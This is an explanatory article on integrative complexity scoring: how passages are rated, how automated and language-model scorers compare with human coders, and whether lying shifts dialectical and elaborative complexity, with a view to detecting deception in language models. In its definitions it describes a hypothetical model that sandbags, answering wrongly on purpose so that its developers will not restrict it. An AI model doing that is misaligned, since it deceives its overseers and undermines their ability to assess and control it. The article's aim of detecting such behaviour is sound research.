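# Can Integrative Complexity Scores Reveal Deception or Motivated Reasoning in Language Models?

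## What integrative complexity measures and how a passage is scored

Integrative complexity is a psychological measure of how people structure what they say or write. A text scores low for presenting an issue from one angle, higher for recognizing other angles as legitimate, and higher still for explaining how they relate to each other. Psychologists have mostly applied the measure to political leaders, but Conway, Thoemmes and colleagues (2008), in *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, found that when people lied by arguing against their own attitudes, they wrote with less of one kind of complexity and more of another. The same change might reveal when the output of a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which generates text) is deceptive. No one appears to have published a study that scores honest and deceptive model outputs this way, so any answer has to start with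 research on people.

Deception means trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, so an honest mistake does not count. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion the reasoner wanted in advance. The reasoner may not be lying or even aware of the bias. For instance, a football fan who thinks every penalty against the home team is unjust is usually sincere. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A language model would be sandbagging if it gave wrong answers to questions it could answer, for example because a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It is ordinary text, so a scorer can in principle rate it like any other text.

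### From a personality trait to a score for texts

The measure comes from personality theory. In 1961 the psychologists Harvey, Hunt and Schroder proposed conceptual systems theory, which built on George Kelly's work on the personal categories people use to make sense of the world. They held that people normally develop through four stages of increasingly complex thinking, that different styles of upbringing foster different stages, and that a person can get stuck at any stage before the last. In 1967 Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum of complexity and focused on how people process information in different surroundings.

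Their usual instrument was the Paragraph Completion Test. Participants had a minute or two to turn each of six sentence openings, such as "When I am criticized..." or "Rules...", into a paragraph. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992) report in *Conceptual/integrative complexity* that most scores in most of these studies fell between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, which made it hard to tell people apart. Later researchers gave participants up to ten minutes for each paragraph.

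In 1976 Peter Suedfeld and a colleague named Rank applied the same scale to archival documents written by people who had never taken a psychological test. A year later Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock used it on leaders' statements during international crises. Complexity fell between the early phase and the climax of the crises that led to the First World War and the Korean War. It held steady or rose in the Agadir Incident of 1911, the Berlin Blockade and the Cuban Missile Crisis, all of which ended without war. Researchers could now study people without their cooperation, as long as they had connected prose to score. The idea of scoring a language model depends on this step, since a model's output is also prose that someone else has to interpret.

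Working with archives also shifted attention from who thinks complexly to when they do. Psychologists now mostly use "conceptual complexity" for the trait, the level at which a person habitually operates, and "integrative complexity" for the state, the level a person shows in a particular situation. The standard example is the American Civil War general Robert E. Lee. In *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003) describe his complexity as generally high for most of his adult life. During the war it dropped from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army ran short of men and supplies, then rose sharply once he had decided to surrender. One general is thin evidence, but results from the paragraph test also suggest that complexity is partly stable and varies a good deal. When people take the test twice on topics from the same domain, their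 scores correlate in the .80s to .90s (1 would be a perfect match). Across different domains, according to Suedfeld and colleagues, the correlation drops to between the .40s and the .70s.

Using integrative complexity to detect lies depends on how a writer's score changes with circumstances. The hope is that lying shifts the score from what it would otherwise have been, but many other things shift it too. Fatigue, time pressure and too much information lower complexity. It rises when two values that the writer holds about equally dear conflict, or when the writer expects to discuss their view with a stranger whose opinion they don't know. Written answers tend to score higher than spoken ones, and politicians in government tend to score higher than politicians attacking the government. People may also choose a level of complexity for its effect on the audience, whatever they privately think,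 which psychologists call impression management.

### What a scorer needs to see

The integrative complexity scale is based on two concepts, differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising at least two legitimate perspectives on an issue, or two dimensions of it. Integration means connecting them, for example through a trade-off or a synthesis. A passage can show differentiation without integration, but not the reverse.

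Scorers rate one stretch of text about a single idea at a time, usually a paragraph. They can split a long paragraph that covers two ideas or merge several short ones that cover the same idea. They exclude quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks, as well as plain description, which contains no judgement or evaluation to score. Excluding description matters a good deal for language models, because a statement such as "The file contains 340 rows" could be an important lie but can't be scored.

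*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown, Ballard, Bluck and colleagues, 1992) sets out the levels. A passage scores 1 if it shows no differentiation. The author applies a single standard, and everything in the passage falls on the same side of it. Length and detail don't raise the score. In the practice material, a passage by Queen Elizabeth I about the Irish rebel Tyrone scores 1 because it expresses one opinion with a lot of description.

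A score of 3 requires at least two distinct dimensions or viewpoints, with no connection between them. Suedfeld and colleagues illustrate it with a speaker on health policy who says the government must still talk to the provinces about how large a programme should be, what it would cost and what it would save in hospitals. The speaker lists these considerations but does not connect them. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, which explain the official answers to the practice passages, state that a paragraph can contain many differentiations and still get only a 3.

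For a score of 5, the author has to state a connection between ideas. The connection can be a trade-off between conflicting goals, a broader category that covers both ideas, a shared attribute, an account of how the ideas influence each other, or an explanation of why reasonable people see the same event differently. Simple cause and effect does not qualify. In one practice passage, admirers of the poet Tennyson have affected the author's opinion, but it has not affected them. The guidelines treat this one-way influence as no integration.

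A score of 7 requires all this plus a general principle that explains how the particular connections work and where they stop holding. The even scores are for passages that only hint at the next level. A passage scored 2 typically contains a qualification, such as "I guess" or "there are exceptions", without spelling out a second view. At 4 the connection is implied, and at 6 the overarching principle is visible but not fully worked out.

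### One question answered at three levels

The answers below are invented to fit the manual's criteria, and no certified coder has scored them. Take the question of whether a city should charge drivers a fee to enter its centre. An answer at 1 might run:

> Yes. The centre is choking on cars and everyone knows it. A fee is the only thing that will get people out of them, and the drivers who complain are just being selfish.

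Opponents do appear here, but only so that the writer can wave them away. Differentiation requires treating the other view as one that a sensible person could hold. At 3:

> A fee would clear the streets and let the buses run on time. On the other hand, it would hit cleaners and nurses on the night shift, who have no bus to take.

Now two considerations have weight, and the writer leaves them lying side by side. If the answer had gone on to say that the city will need to find some sort of balance, it would probably get a 4, since that remark implies a trade-off without describing one. An answer at 5 describes it:

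> A fee would clear the streets, but it would also hurt night-shift workers who have no bus to take. A higher fee would mean fewer cars but a greater burden on people who can't switch. So the city should charge enough to keep the buses moving by day and nothing at night, and accept a few more cars to be fair to those workers.

The writer has explained how the two goals conflict and how much of one is worth giving up for the other. To score a 7, the writer would have to go further, perhaps by arguing that charging for something people need is fair only to the extent that they have an alternative. The writer might then use that principle to explain why the conflict is severe at night and mild during the day, and describe the kind of city where the scheme would no longer make sense.

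The score does not depend on whether an answer takes a position or whether a reader agrees with it. All three answers take a position or could easily be revised to take one, and a reader might well agree with the first and disagree with the third.

### Why "on the other hand" is only a flag

The answer at 3 contains the phrase "on the other hand", which the manual treats as a "content flag", an expression that should make a scorer look more closely. "Absolutely" and "everyone agrees" are flags for a possible 1, while "on the other hand" and "nevertheless" are flags for a possible 3. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that a flag is neither necessary nor sufficient for the score, and that it can appear in passages that deserve a higher or lower score.

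A contrasting phrase doesn't always introduce a second perspective. In the sentence "Shopkeepers say the fee would ruin them; on the other hand, shopkeepers say that about everything," the writer dismisses the shopkeepers' view, so there is no second perspective. The health-policy passage, however, scores a 3 without any contrasting phrase. Much smaller words can also mislead people learning to score. The University of British Columbia guidelines describe a practice passage about public television in which "also" leads some scorers to credit the author with a second point. None of them can say what that point is, because the passage doesn't contain one, and the correct score is 1.

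Complexity scores correlate with word count, sentence length and the use of long words, but Suedfeld and colleagues note that these links account for only a small part of the variation. They concluded in 1992 that mechanical measures of writing style could not replace complexity scoring. AutoIC, a program that estimates complexity from words and phrases, provided a harder test of that conclusion much later.

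### Two ways to get the same score

Since the scale accepts either different perspectives or different dimensions, two texts can earn the same number in quite different ways. Conway and colleagues gave these ways separate names in 2008. Dialectical complexity comes from the tension between two or more competing perspectives. Elaborative complexity comes from developing one perspective in several connected ways. Here is a dialectical answer to the question about the city fee:

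> Shopkeepers have a point when they say a fee could send their customers to the malls on the ring road. Parents who want their children to be able to cycle to school also have a point.

And an elaborative one:

> A fee is a good idea. It would reduce traffic, so a bus ride that now takes forty minutes might take twenty-five. It would also give the city its own income while the national government keeps cutting the transport grant.

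Both answers deserve an overall 3. The dialectical answer accepts two opposing views but develops neither. The elaborative answer argues only one side, but it distinguishes two benefits, one to traffic and one to the city's finances, and says something about each. Integration can also be elaborative. Suppose the writer added that faster buses would attract more passengers, that their fares would increase the city's income, and that the income would buy more buses. The two benefits would then reinforce each other, and the passage would be approaching a 5 even though it never mentioned an opposing view.

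*Politicized climate change communication* (Repke, 2015), a University of Montana psychology thesis, describes how a coder gives each passage an overall score, a dialectical score and an elaborative score, all on the same scale from 1 to 7. The subtype scores do not add up to the overall score, but at least one of them has to equal it. The shopkeepers-and-parents answer would get 3 overall, 3 for dialectical and 1 for elaborative complexity. The bus-ride answer would get 3 overall, 1 for dialectical and 3 for elaborative, so the overall score alone would not distinguish the two. The subtypes matter for studying lies because the overall score may barely change if one subtype score goes down while the other goes up.

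Elaborative complexity is harder to identify. Repke's appendix gives as a clear example a tirade about Israel, in which the speaker declares that the Israelis are all alike, that nothing will change their thinking, and that the situation is hopeless and highly explosive. The same passage appears in the practice sets. According to the guidelines, it is a model example of a 1 until the last sentence, where "hopeless" and "highly explosive" count as two different opinions of the situation and raise the score to 3. In another practice passage, the author lists reasons for finding an island very pleasant, and under the guidelines that list counts as support for a single opinion. The passage scores 2, and only because of a couple of qualifications. A list of reasons is hard to distinguish from a set of distinct dimensions, and an elaborative score of 3 may depend on how a coder makes that distinction.

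### How scorers learn, and how well they agree

Judgements like these take practice. In 1992 people usually learned to score in a workshop of up to two weeks under an experienced scorer. By the early 2000s they could also train alone with materials from Suedfeld's laboratory. Learners following the University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* read an introductory chapter and the manual, work through sets of deliberately awkward paragraphs, and then take a test without help. To qualify, a scorer needs a correlation of at least .85 with an expert's scores or, according to the 1992 chapter, 85 per cent agreement.

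A correlation of .85 is high for this kind of work, but it means that roughly a quarter of the variation in a newly qualified coder's scores is not shared with the expert's (.85 squared is about .72). Correlation is also unaffected by constant differences, so a coder who scored every passage exactly one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the expert.

Experts also disagree. The University of British Columbia guidelines score one practice passage, in which a man compares himself with his brother, as "4 or 5" and treat both scores as legitimate. Another passage, about antiseptics and wartime medicine, was a 3 in the answer key for years, until participants at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at enough of an overarching idea to allow a 4.

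Researchers deal with this mostly by averaging. In archival work, they draw at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period, remove details that would identify the source, and use the mean score. The measure's track record therefore comes mostly from averages over several passages rather than from individual scores.

Coders agree slightly less on the two subtypes than on the overall score. In Repke's study, six qualified coders with extra training in the subtypes scored 147 paragraphs of news about climate change. On a consistency index with a maximum of 1, they reached .82 for the overall score, .78 for dialectical complexity and .73 for elaborative complexity. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because any score more than two points from the coders' average had already been replaced with that average.

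### Complex is not the same as right

Integrative complexity measures how people think about an issue, regardless of what they conclude. A high score does not necessarily indicate wisdom or honesty, though Suedfeld and colleagues complain that scholars who like negotiated compromises often read it that way. They respond with historical cases. At the Munich Conference of 1938, Neville Chamberlain spoke with comparatively high complexity. His policy tried to balance deterring Germany with reassuring it that Britain understood its legitimate security concerns. Hitler's complexity was low, and he outmanoeuvred Chamberlain. Winston Churchill also took a simple view, that Nazi Germany was a gangster state that understood only force, and most historians now side with him.

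American abolitionists of the 1850s demanded an end to slavery even if it meant civil war or the break-up of the Union, and their statements were integratively simple. Moderates in both parties, who opposed slavery but also wanted to keep the country together, made more complex statements and correctly predicted that the abolitionists' course could lead to enormous bloodshed. Most people today nevertheless think the abolitionists were morally right.

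Suedfeld and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate that complexity guarantees neither virtue nor accuracy. Other cases in which the more complex party comes out ahead would hardly weaken that argument. The researchers also cite an experiment with a computer-based decision aid that found no relation between how complex decisions were and how good they were.

Repke's climate articles, which came from the websites of the American news channels Fox News and MSNBC, allow a rough check of whether complexity scores track accuracy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had judged 92 per cent of MSNBC's climate segments accurate and only 28 per cent of Fox's. Despite this gap, the complexity scores hardly differed. Dialectical complexity averaged 1.48 for Fox and 1.39 for MSNBC, and elaborative complexity averaged 1.55 for Fox and 1.64 for MSNBC. Neither difference was statistically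 significant. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figures are for television and the complexity scores are for web articles.

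## How computers score integrative complexity

A widely used language model produces more text in a day than a team of human coders could score in a year. Even at two minutes a passage, one coder would need more than 300 hours to score 10,000 answers. Researchers who score by hand therefore use samples. In a study of American presidents' State of the Union speeches, they scored 679 paragraphs, less than 4 per cent of the material. A sample is enough to describe a president, but finding the few answers in which a model lied would require scoring nearly all of them.

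Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (*The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, 2019) used software to score more than 400,000 Reddit posts and comments within hours. Programs vary widely in how closely their scores match a trained human's.

### AutoIC gives points for words and phrases

Conway and colleagues published AutoIC in 2014. Experienced human scorers reviewed words and phrases that might signal complex or simple thinking, added synonyms, and checked the list against expert-scored passages. The list contains more than 3,500 root words and phrases. Many roots cover several forms, so "complex" also matches "complexity" and "complexly".

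The program first cuts a document into paragraphs of equal size and gives each a starting score of 1. The listed words belong to 13 categories, each weighted by how likely its words are to signal complexity. "On the other hand" nearly always introduces a second view, so it adds 2 points. "Apart from" is a weaker sign because it can introduce a new consideration ("quite apart from the war") or just mean distance ("I do not wish to be apart from you").

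A paragraph without integration phrases scores 1 + *d* or 3, whichever is smaller, where *d* is the number of points for differentiation. Only phrases from the integration lists, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with", can raise the score above 3, and they count only after the differentiation words have brought it to 3. The program then averages the paragraph scores, so a document can score 2.4, which no human coder would give to a single passage.

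AutoIC also scores dialectical and elaborative complexity separately, according to the University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page. The page directs academic researchers to a free version. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives "however" as an example of a dialectical marker and "in addition" as an example of an elaborative one.

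Here is an invented passage about the city fee from the previous section:

> Shopkeepers say the fee would ruin them. On the other hand, they said the same about the bus lane, and their outrage is proportional to the number of cameras.

Suppose no other words in the passage are on the list. The score starts at 1, and "on the other hand" raises it to 3. Repeating that phrase would add nothing, but the score is now high enough for integration phrases to count, so "proportional to" raises it above 3. A human scorer would give the passage a 1, because the writer only dismisses the shopkeepers' view.

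AutoIC can also score a text too low. The level 5 answer in the previous section describes its trade-off in everyday words, and AutoIC can't score it above 3 unless one of those words is on an integration list. AutoIC also divides text by length, whereas human scorers divide it by ideas. If a cut falls in the middle of a trade-off, each half gets its own score.

### How well AutoIC matches human scorers

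Across the nine datasets in the original validation, AutoIC's scores correlated with human experts' scores at .46 on average for single paragraphs and .82 for whole documents, both below the .85 that a human trainee needs to qualify as a scorer. The two sets of scores therefore share about a fifth of their variation for paragraphs and about two thirds for documents. For paragraphs that the developers had not used to build the program, the correlation was .41. Later comparisons on new material found paragraph correlations between .46 and .53.

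Scores are more accurate for whole documents than for single paragraphs because errors partly cancel out. A misleading phrase raises one paragraph's score, a trade-off expressed in words that aren't on the program's list lowers another's, and the average is about right. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. If a language model habitually wrote "on the other hand" without presenting a second view, its average would be too high no matter how many answers were scored. Averaging also can't help when there is only one short answer to judge, a problem discussed in a later section.

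*Finding uncommon ground*, a study of extremist web forums, reports a more favorable figure for AutoIC, with a consistency of .72 on a standard test document, compared with .85 for human scorers. But the researchers used the program to score individual forum posts, and the paragraph correlations are probably a better guide for texts that short. They chose AutoIC because it was practical for a large dataset, though they acknowledged that hand coding is the most accurate method.

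In 2020 the developers reported five more tests, two of them deliberately easy. Classic philosophy ought to be more complex than political speeches or ordinary people's essays about their beliefs, and AutoIC gave 14 philosophical works an average of 2.60, compared with 2.10 for State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for the essays. It also scored samples of philosophy above Donald Trump's 2016 debates with Hillary Clinton in all 153 comparisons. Any useful program should pass these tests, but one that merely detected formal prose might pass them too.

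For the remaining tests, the developers repeated published studies with AutoIC in place of human coders. One study had found that counselling sessions with smokers who went on to quit were less complex than those with smokers who tried and failed. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations with human scoring. AutoIC found a difference of 0.39 across all the sessions and 0.77 on the paragraphs that the humans had scored, the latter very close to the human result.

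AutoIC had more trouble with the presidential speeches. Human coders had found that complexity fell by 0.33 standard deviations over a president's first term. AutoIC's scores showed a fall of only 0.06, which was still statistically significant because the sample contained 18,495 paragraphs. Human coders had also found that the pattern over the term depended on whether the president won re-election, but AutoIC's scores showed no sign of this. The link between complexity and presidents' extraversion also disappeared, with a correlation of .36 using the human scores and −.08 using AutoIC's.

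In the last test, both methods scored conservative politicians' speech as less complex than liberal politicians' speech, though the correlation was −.37 with one method and only −.12 with the other. Neither method showed a meaningful difference among ordinary citizens.

The developers point out that a failed replication might count against the original finding, since the human coders had read so little of the speeches. Still, most effects kept the same direction, and many were smaller. If lying changes a model's complexity by a modest amount, a small study using AutoIC could easily miss it.

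### LIWC and readability scores measure something else

Many researchers have used a more general tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The program reports how much of a text falls into categories such as negation or words about causes, and also gives a score for analytic thinking. This score has a correlation of .14 with expert scores of integrative complexity, so the two share about 2 per cent of their variation. Some published articles nevertheless treat it as a direct measure of integrative complexity.

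Other researchers build a formula from LIWC's categories. They add the scores for long words and for words of discrepancy ("should"), tentativeness ("maybe"), inclusion ("and"), causation, insight and inhibition, then subtract those for certainty ("always"), negation ("not") and exclusion ("but"). In *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues tested this formula on 4,800 online comments about religion and secularism, half in English and half in German, which trained coders had scored by hand. The formula's scores were almost unrelated to the human scores, with correlations of −.07 in English and .01 in German.

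The weights are a large part of the problem. The formula subtracts points for "but", although "but" is one of the most common ways to introduce a second consideration. When Dobbrick and colleagues used a regression to set the weights for the English comments, exclusion words such as "but" received as much as +21 for every −1 on long words. The formula gives exclusion words −1 and long words +1.

Readability formulas also measure integrative complexity poorly. The Flesch-Kincaid score, which uses only sentence length and syllable counts, correlated very weakly with hand-coded complexity in both languages. This isn't surprising, since a long sentence full of long words can express a single rigid opinion.

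A study that reports LIWC's analytic-thinking score or a readability grade has not measured integrative complexity. Neither has a study that uses the ten-category formula, unless the researchers have checked the formula against human scores on the same kind of text. Its inventors developed it for Swiss parliamentary debates, and it may do better there. Finding that a model's lies had lower analytic-thinking scores than its honest answers might be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the lies included fewer perspectives.

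### Programs that learn from human scores

LIWC's categories contain useful information once a program learns to weigh them. Dobbrick and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the human scores of the hand-coded comments from their category scores. When the forest used the formula's ten categories, its predictions for comments outside the training set correlated with the human scores at .68 in English and .67 in German. When it used all the categories, the correlations rose to .70 and .71. Programs trained on the full text of the comments did only slightly better, reaching .73 and .72 at best.

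The researchers call their method a "glass box" because it lets them see which categories matter. They measure a category's importance by shuffling its values at random and checking how much the predictions get worse. Exclusion words, discrepancy words and long words were important, as one might hope, but so was punctuation, which doesn't show that a writer recognizes different perspectives. The program had learned what complex comments look like in this collection, and it might well do worse on a language model's answers, because language models punctuate more carefully than most people on Facebook.

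Robertson and colleagues argue that integrative complexity concerns how people say things more than what they say, so scoring should consider sentence construction as well as vocabulary. Their model combined 312 vocabulary features with 45 measures of how often each part of speech occurs. They trained it on 639 hand-scored passages and then evaluated it on the official 30-passage test for human coders.

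The new model beat AutoIC on F1, a measure of how well a program finds the passages at each level without mislabelling others (1 is perfect). AutoIC scored 0.40, while the new model scored 0.46 according to the paper's text and 0.49 according to its results table. Neither program correctly identified any of the five passages above level 4. AutoIC's errors were smaller on average, and the comparison may have been slightly unfair to it because the researchers rounded its scores down, so a 2.9 counted as a 2.

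AutoIC's developers in turn tested the rival model on the comparisons between Trump and the philosophers. It ranked philosophy higher in only 51 of 153 cases, so each team's program did better on the test that team had chosen. The rival model gives only whole numbers, it gave every philosophical sample a 3, and ties counted as failures. With three debates and 51 samples of philosophy, 51 successes mean that the model scored one debate below 3 and the other two at 3 or above. This is a poor result for a model that should separate Kant from a presidential debate, but it rests on only three scores for Trump.

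Neither test covered the two subtypes, elaborative and dialectical complexity, which matter most for studying lies. In 2024, a Chinese team trained a neural network to predict them separately, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to create extra training text. On English passages, the network's rankings correlated with human scores at .62 for overall complexity, .60 for elaborative and .51 for dialectical. On Chinese passages, with no Chinese training examples, all three correlations dropped to between .31 and .33. With a small number of examples, the overall and elaborative correlations rose to .73, while the dialectical correlation rose to .51, the same as in English. If lying lowers one subtype and raises the other, a program that is noticeably worse at scoring one of them will measure part of that pattern less accurately.

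### Language models as scorers

A language model processes whole passages, so it should be able to detect that the writer of the shopkeeper passage is mocking the shopkeepers. However, no one appears to have published a test in which a language model scored integrative complexity directly from the manual and certified coders scored the same passages. Such a test would need new passages, because the official practice material and explanations of its answers are online and may be in a model's training data.

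In *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) had a language model write small programs that measure features of a text, such as sentence structure and connecting words, then used a regression on these features to predict human complexity scores. They tested the predictions on held-out passages with a statistic that, unlike an ordinary correlation, penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low. Agreement was .77 on 155 expert-scored training texts and .73 on 2,344 online comments. These are good results, especially for short texts, but the language model only wrote the measuring programs and did not score the passages itself.

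Madl and Cook-Greuter tested direct prompting on a related measure, ego development, which describes how maturely a person makes sense of the world. Experts judge it from how people complete a set of sentences. Given the full scoring manual, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the expert's stage for 40 per cent of people, and its reasoning model o3 for 45 per cent. Always guessing the most common stage would have matched 36 per cent. A system the researchers trained for the task reached 86 per cent, about the level of a certified human scorer. But the researchers prompted GPT-4o and o3 to output only a stage, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. A newer model with room to explain its judgement might do much better.

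Results for simpler judgements are more encouraging. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had language models classify 347 adults' accounts of workplace conflicts for perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise, among other things. The models agreed with expert coders more than 80 per cent of the time. The best had a median kappa of .80, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective-taking resembles differentiation, and looking for a compromise is one way to integrate. But scoring integrative complexity also requires deciding whether a connection is explicit, implied or missing, and a model that spots compromises well may still do this poorly.

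Karvetski and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of integrative complexity research, had GPT-4o rate 55,463 written explanations of forecasts on 60 reasoning patterns, including dialectical and elaborative reasoning. The ratings cost about $400. A combined score from these ratings predicted forecast accuracy better (a correlation of .19) than a combined score from older tools, including AutoIC (.06). This suggests that the ratings measure a real feature of the reasoning. But the researchers compared the ratings with forecast accuracy, not with expert complexity scores, so the study doesn't show whether the dialectical and elaborative ratings match a trained coder's.

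The ratings also depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a kappa of .59 across the patterns. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time instead of all 60 together, only 60 per cent of its scores stayed the same. Anyone comparing honest and deceptive answers would therefore have to use the same model and prompt throughout, because a difference caused by changing either could be mistaken for a difference between the texts.

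Disagreement between models can still help identify texts that are hard to score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human experts fell from 93 to 60 per cent on texts where language models disagreed about the label. A researcher could have several models score every answer and send the disputed ones to trained coders, though some of those answers may have no clear score.

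### Agreement is not accuracy, and length is not complexity

Models can also agree with each other and all be wrong. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had language models write decision-making exercises at three levels of difficulty. Five models from different companies then rated how complex the exercises were. On the 44 exercises that all five rated, the reliability of their average rating was .997 out of 1, partly because the exercises were designed to range from simple to complex.

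Such a figure shows that the judges give consistent ratings (reliability), but not that the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure (validity). To check validity, the researchers would have needed an outside standard, such as human experts' ratings, which they didn't have. They also measured the complexity of a task, which depends on things like the number of steps and the amount of conflicting information. Even a perfectly valid measure of that wouldn't score integrative complexity, which concerns how a writer handles perspectives.

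In addition to using the five judges, Doleh and colleagues scored 4,238 exercises with a fixed formula. The formula's scores correlated with word count at .91, and still at .86 after they controlled for the intended level of difficulty. Ranking the exercises by word count alone would have given nearly the same order. It is unknown whether length also influenced the five judges, because the .91 applies only to the formula.

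People also mistake length for quality. In the forecasting study by Karvetski and colleagues, human ratings of an explanation's quality correlated at .62 with a measure of its length, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the individual forecast. Automatic raters may also favour elaborate text. In a comparison of 4,813 answers to a creativity test, they rated ChatGPT's answers above human ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how elaborate the answers were.

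Some builders of complexity scorers have tried to limit the effect of text length. When Dobbrick and colleagues used all of LIWC's categories, they removed word count from their model, because more complex comments tended to be longer and the model could have relied on length. Robertson and colleagues recorded only whether a listed word appeared, not how often, so that long texts wouldn't score higher just for being long. Neither step fully removes the effect of length, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given word.

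Some of the link between length and complexity is genuine, because describing two views and how they relate takes more words than stating one. A statistical correction for length will therefore remove some real complexity along with the padding. Comparing texts of similar length is better. Robertson and colleagues did this with their Reddit posts and found that posts on a depression forum still scored higher than posts on history and science forums, except among very short posts, where the gap was small.

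Answer length is easier to control with language models than with people. An experimenter can ask a model for an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, each about 150 words long, and discard any pairs that don't match in length. Without a control for length, a model that wrote more when it lied could appear to be thinking more complexly.

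## What happens to complexity when people lie

Lying could change the complexity of what people write for two reasons. Making things up may take effort that leaves less attention for weighing perspectives, or liars may settle on whatever level of complexity makes them easiest to believe. *The Strategic Manipulation of Linguistic Complexity* (Repke, Conway and Houck, 2018) calls the first explanation the cognitive strain model and the second the strategic model. If the strain model is right, a reader can look for a drop in complexity in any lie, but if the strategic model is right, the reader also needs to know what the liar is trying to achieve.

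### What the two models predict

A liar has to keep the truth in mind without revealing it, invent a different account, and check that the account is consistent. According to the cognitive strain model, this uses up mental resources that complex writing also needs. Liars should therefore find it harder to weigh competing views (dialectical complexity) and to connect several points in favour of one view (elaborative complexity), so lies should score lower than honest statements on both.

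Under the strategic model, we can't predict how lying will change complexity without knowing what the liar wants. Take a shopkeeper who secretly likes the idea of a city-centre driving fee but wants the traders' association to think she hates it. Any concession to the other side would make her less convincing, so her dialectical complexity should fall. Her elaborative complexity should rise, because giving several connected objections would make her more convincing. A man hiding a failing gearbox from a buyer may bring up the car's scratched door and poor mileage to seem honest, which would raise his dialectical complexity. A teenager who doesn't want to discuss last night will keep everything short and simple.

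| Model and aim | Dialectical complexity | Elaborative complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive strain, whatever the aim | falls | falls |
| Strategic, to win an argument | falls | rises |
| Strategic, to look fair-minded | rises | may not change |
| Strategic, to end the questions | falls | falls |

The rows for particular aims are inferences. Repke and colleagues make the general claim that liars raise or lower complexity depending on the benefits they see in doing so.

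A fall in both scores is consistent with both models, because the teenager's lie would look like a strained liar's. A rise in either score is more informative, since only the strategic model can explain it. The strategy need not be deliberate, because people adapt to an audience without thinking about it.

### Arguing against one's own attitude

In Study 3 of *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, Conway and colleagues looked at counterattitudinal lying, in which people argue for a position they actually reject. Dialectical complexity fell and elaborative complexity rose, as in the shopkeeper's case. Here is an invented example of an honest passage by someone who opposes the driving fee:

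> I'm against the fee. People who live on the main roads have every right to want cleaner air, but a nurse who finishes work at two in the morning can't get home without a car.

The same person, pretending to support the fee, might write:

> The fee is a great idea. Fewer cars would mean cleaner air on the main roads. The money would also let the city run buses through the night.

Both passages would probably get a 3 overall, the honest one for dialectical complexity and the lie for elaborative complexity.

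Both models predict the fall in dialectical complexity, so it is less informative than the rise in elaborative complexity. Still, the fall is a little odd if strain is the only cause. People who argue against their own attitude already know the arguments on the other side, because they believe them, so mentioning them should take little effort. If liars leave those arguments out anyway, the most likely reason is that mentioning them wouldn't help.

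A mixture of the two models could also produce this pattern. Strain might make it harder to balance competing views, and liars might compensate by giving more reasons for the view they are faking. Researchers could test this by giving some liars an extra mental task, such as remembering a long number. If strain causes the fall in dialectical complexity, the extra task should make the fall larger.

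The paper's abstract gives the direction of the two shifts but not their size. Direction may be enough to choose between theories, but the usefulness of a lie detector depends on size. In the paper's other studies, strongly held attitudes also went with lower dialectical and higher elaborative complexity, so a liar's text may look a lot like that of someone who sincerely holds a strong view.

### How the total score can hide both shifts

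Suppose ten people each write one honest passage and one lie, and all twenty passages score 3 overall. Six of the honest passages get their 3 from dialectical complexity and four get it from elaborative complexity. The other subtype scores 1 each time. Among the lies, three get their 3 from dialectical complexity and seven from elaborative complexity.

The average dialectical score then falls from 2.2 for the honest passages to 1.6 for the lies, while the average elaborative score rises from 1.8 to 2.4. The overall average is 3.0 for both, so a researcher who recorded only that number would conclude that lying makes no difference. Subtracting the dialectical score from the elaborative score shows the change, because the average difference rises from −0.4 to 0.8.

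Real shifts are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If elaborative complexity rises by more than dialectical complexity falls, the overall score may go up, and lies will look more complex than the truth. If elaborative complexity rises by less, the overall score may go down. Two competent studies of the overall score could therefore reach opposite conclusions about lying, even though elaborative complexity rose and dialectical complexity fell in both. Conway and colleagues suggest that separating the subtypes could resolve some apparent conflicts in research on complexity.

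### Four studies from one group

Ten years later, Repke and colleagues tested the two models in three more studies. They scored lies from real life and from experiments for dialectical and elaborative complexity. They concluded that people manipulate the complexity of their language to accomplish specific goals, consistent with the strategic model. Their abstract gives only this overall result, without a direction or an effect size for each study.

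Including real lies was a good idea, because people who lie in an experiment risk very little. But real lies are harder to interpret. Experimenters can have the same person write an honest and a deceptive text on the same topic, whereas a known real lie may differ from the honest statement researchers compare it with in topic, audience and date, all of which can affect complexity. Researchers can also study only the lies that somebody discovered, which may not be typical.

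The strategic model is also hard to refute, because it can attribute a rise in complexity to the liar's wish to sound thoughtful and a fall to the wish to sound sure. To test the model, researchers have to specify the liar's aim and the expected direction of change for each subtype before they score anything. Anyone using a detector based on the model also has to specify the author's aim, but they can only guess it, and the author may be lying about that too.

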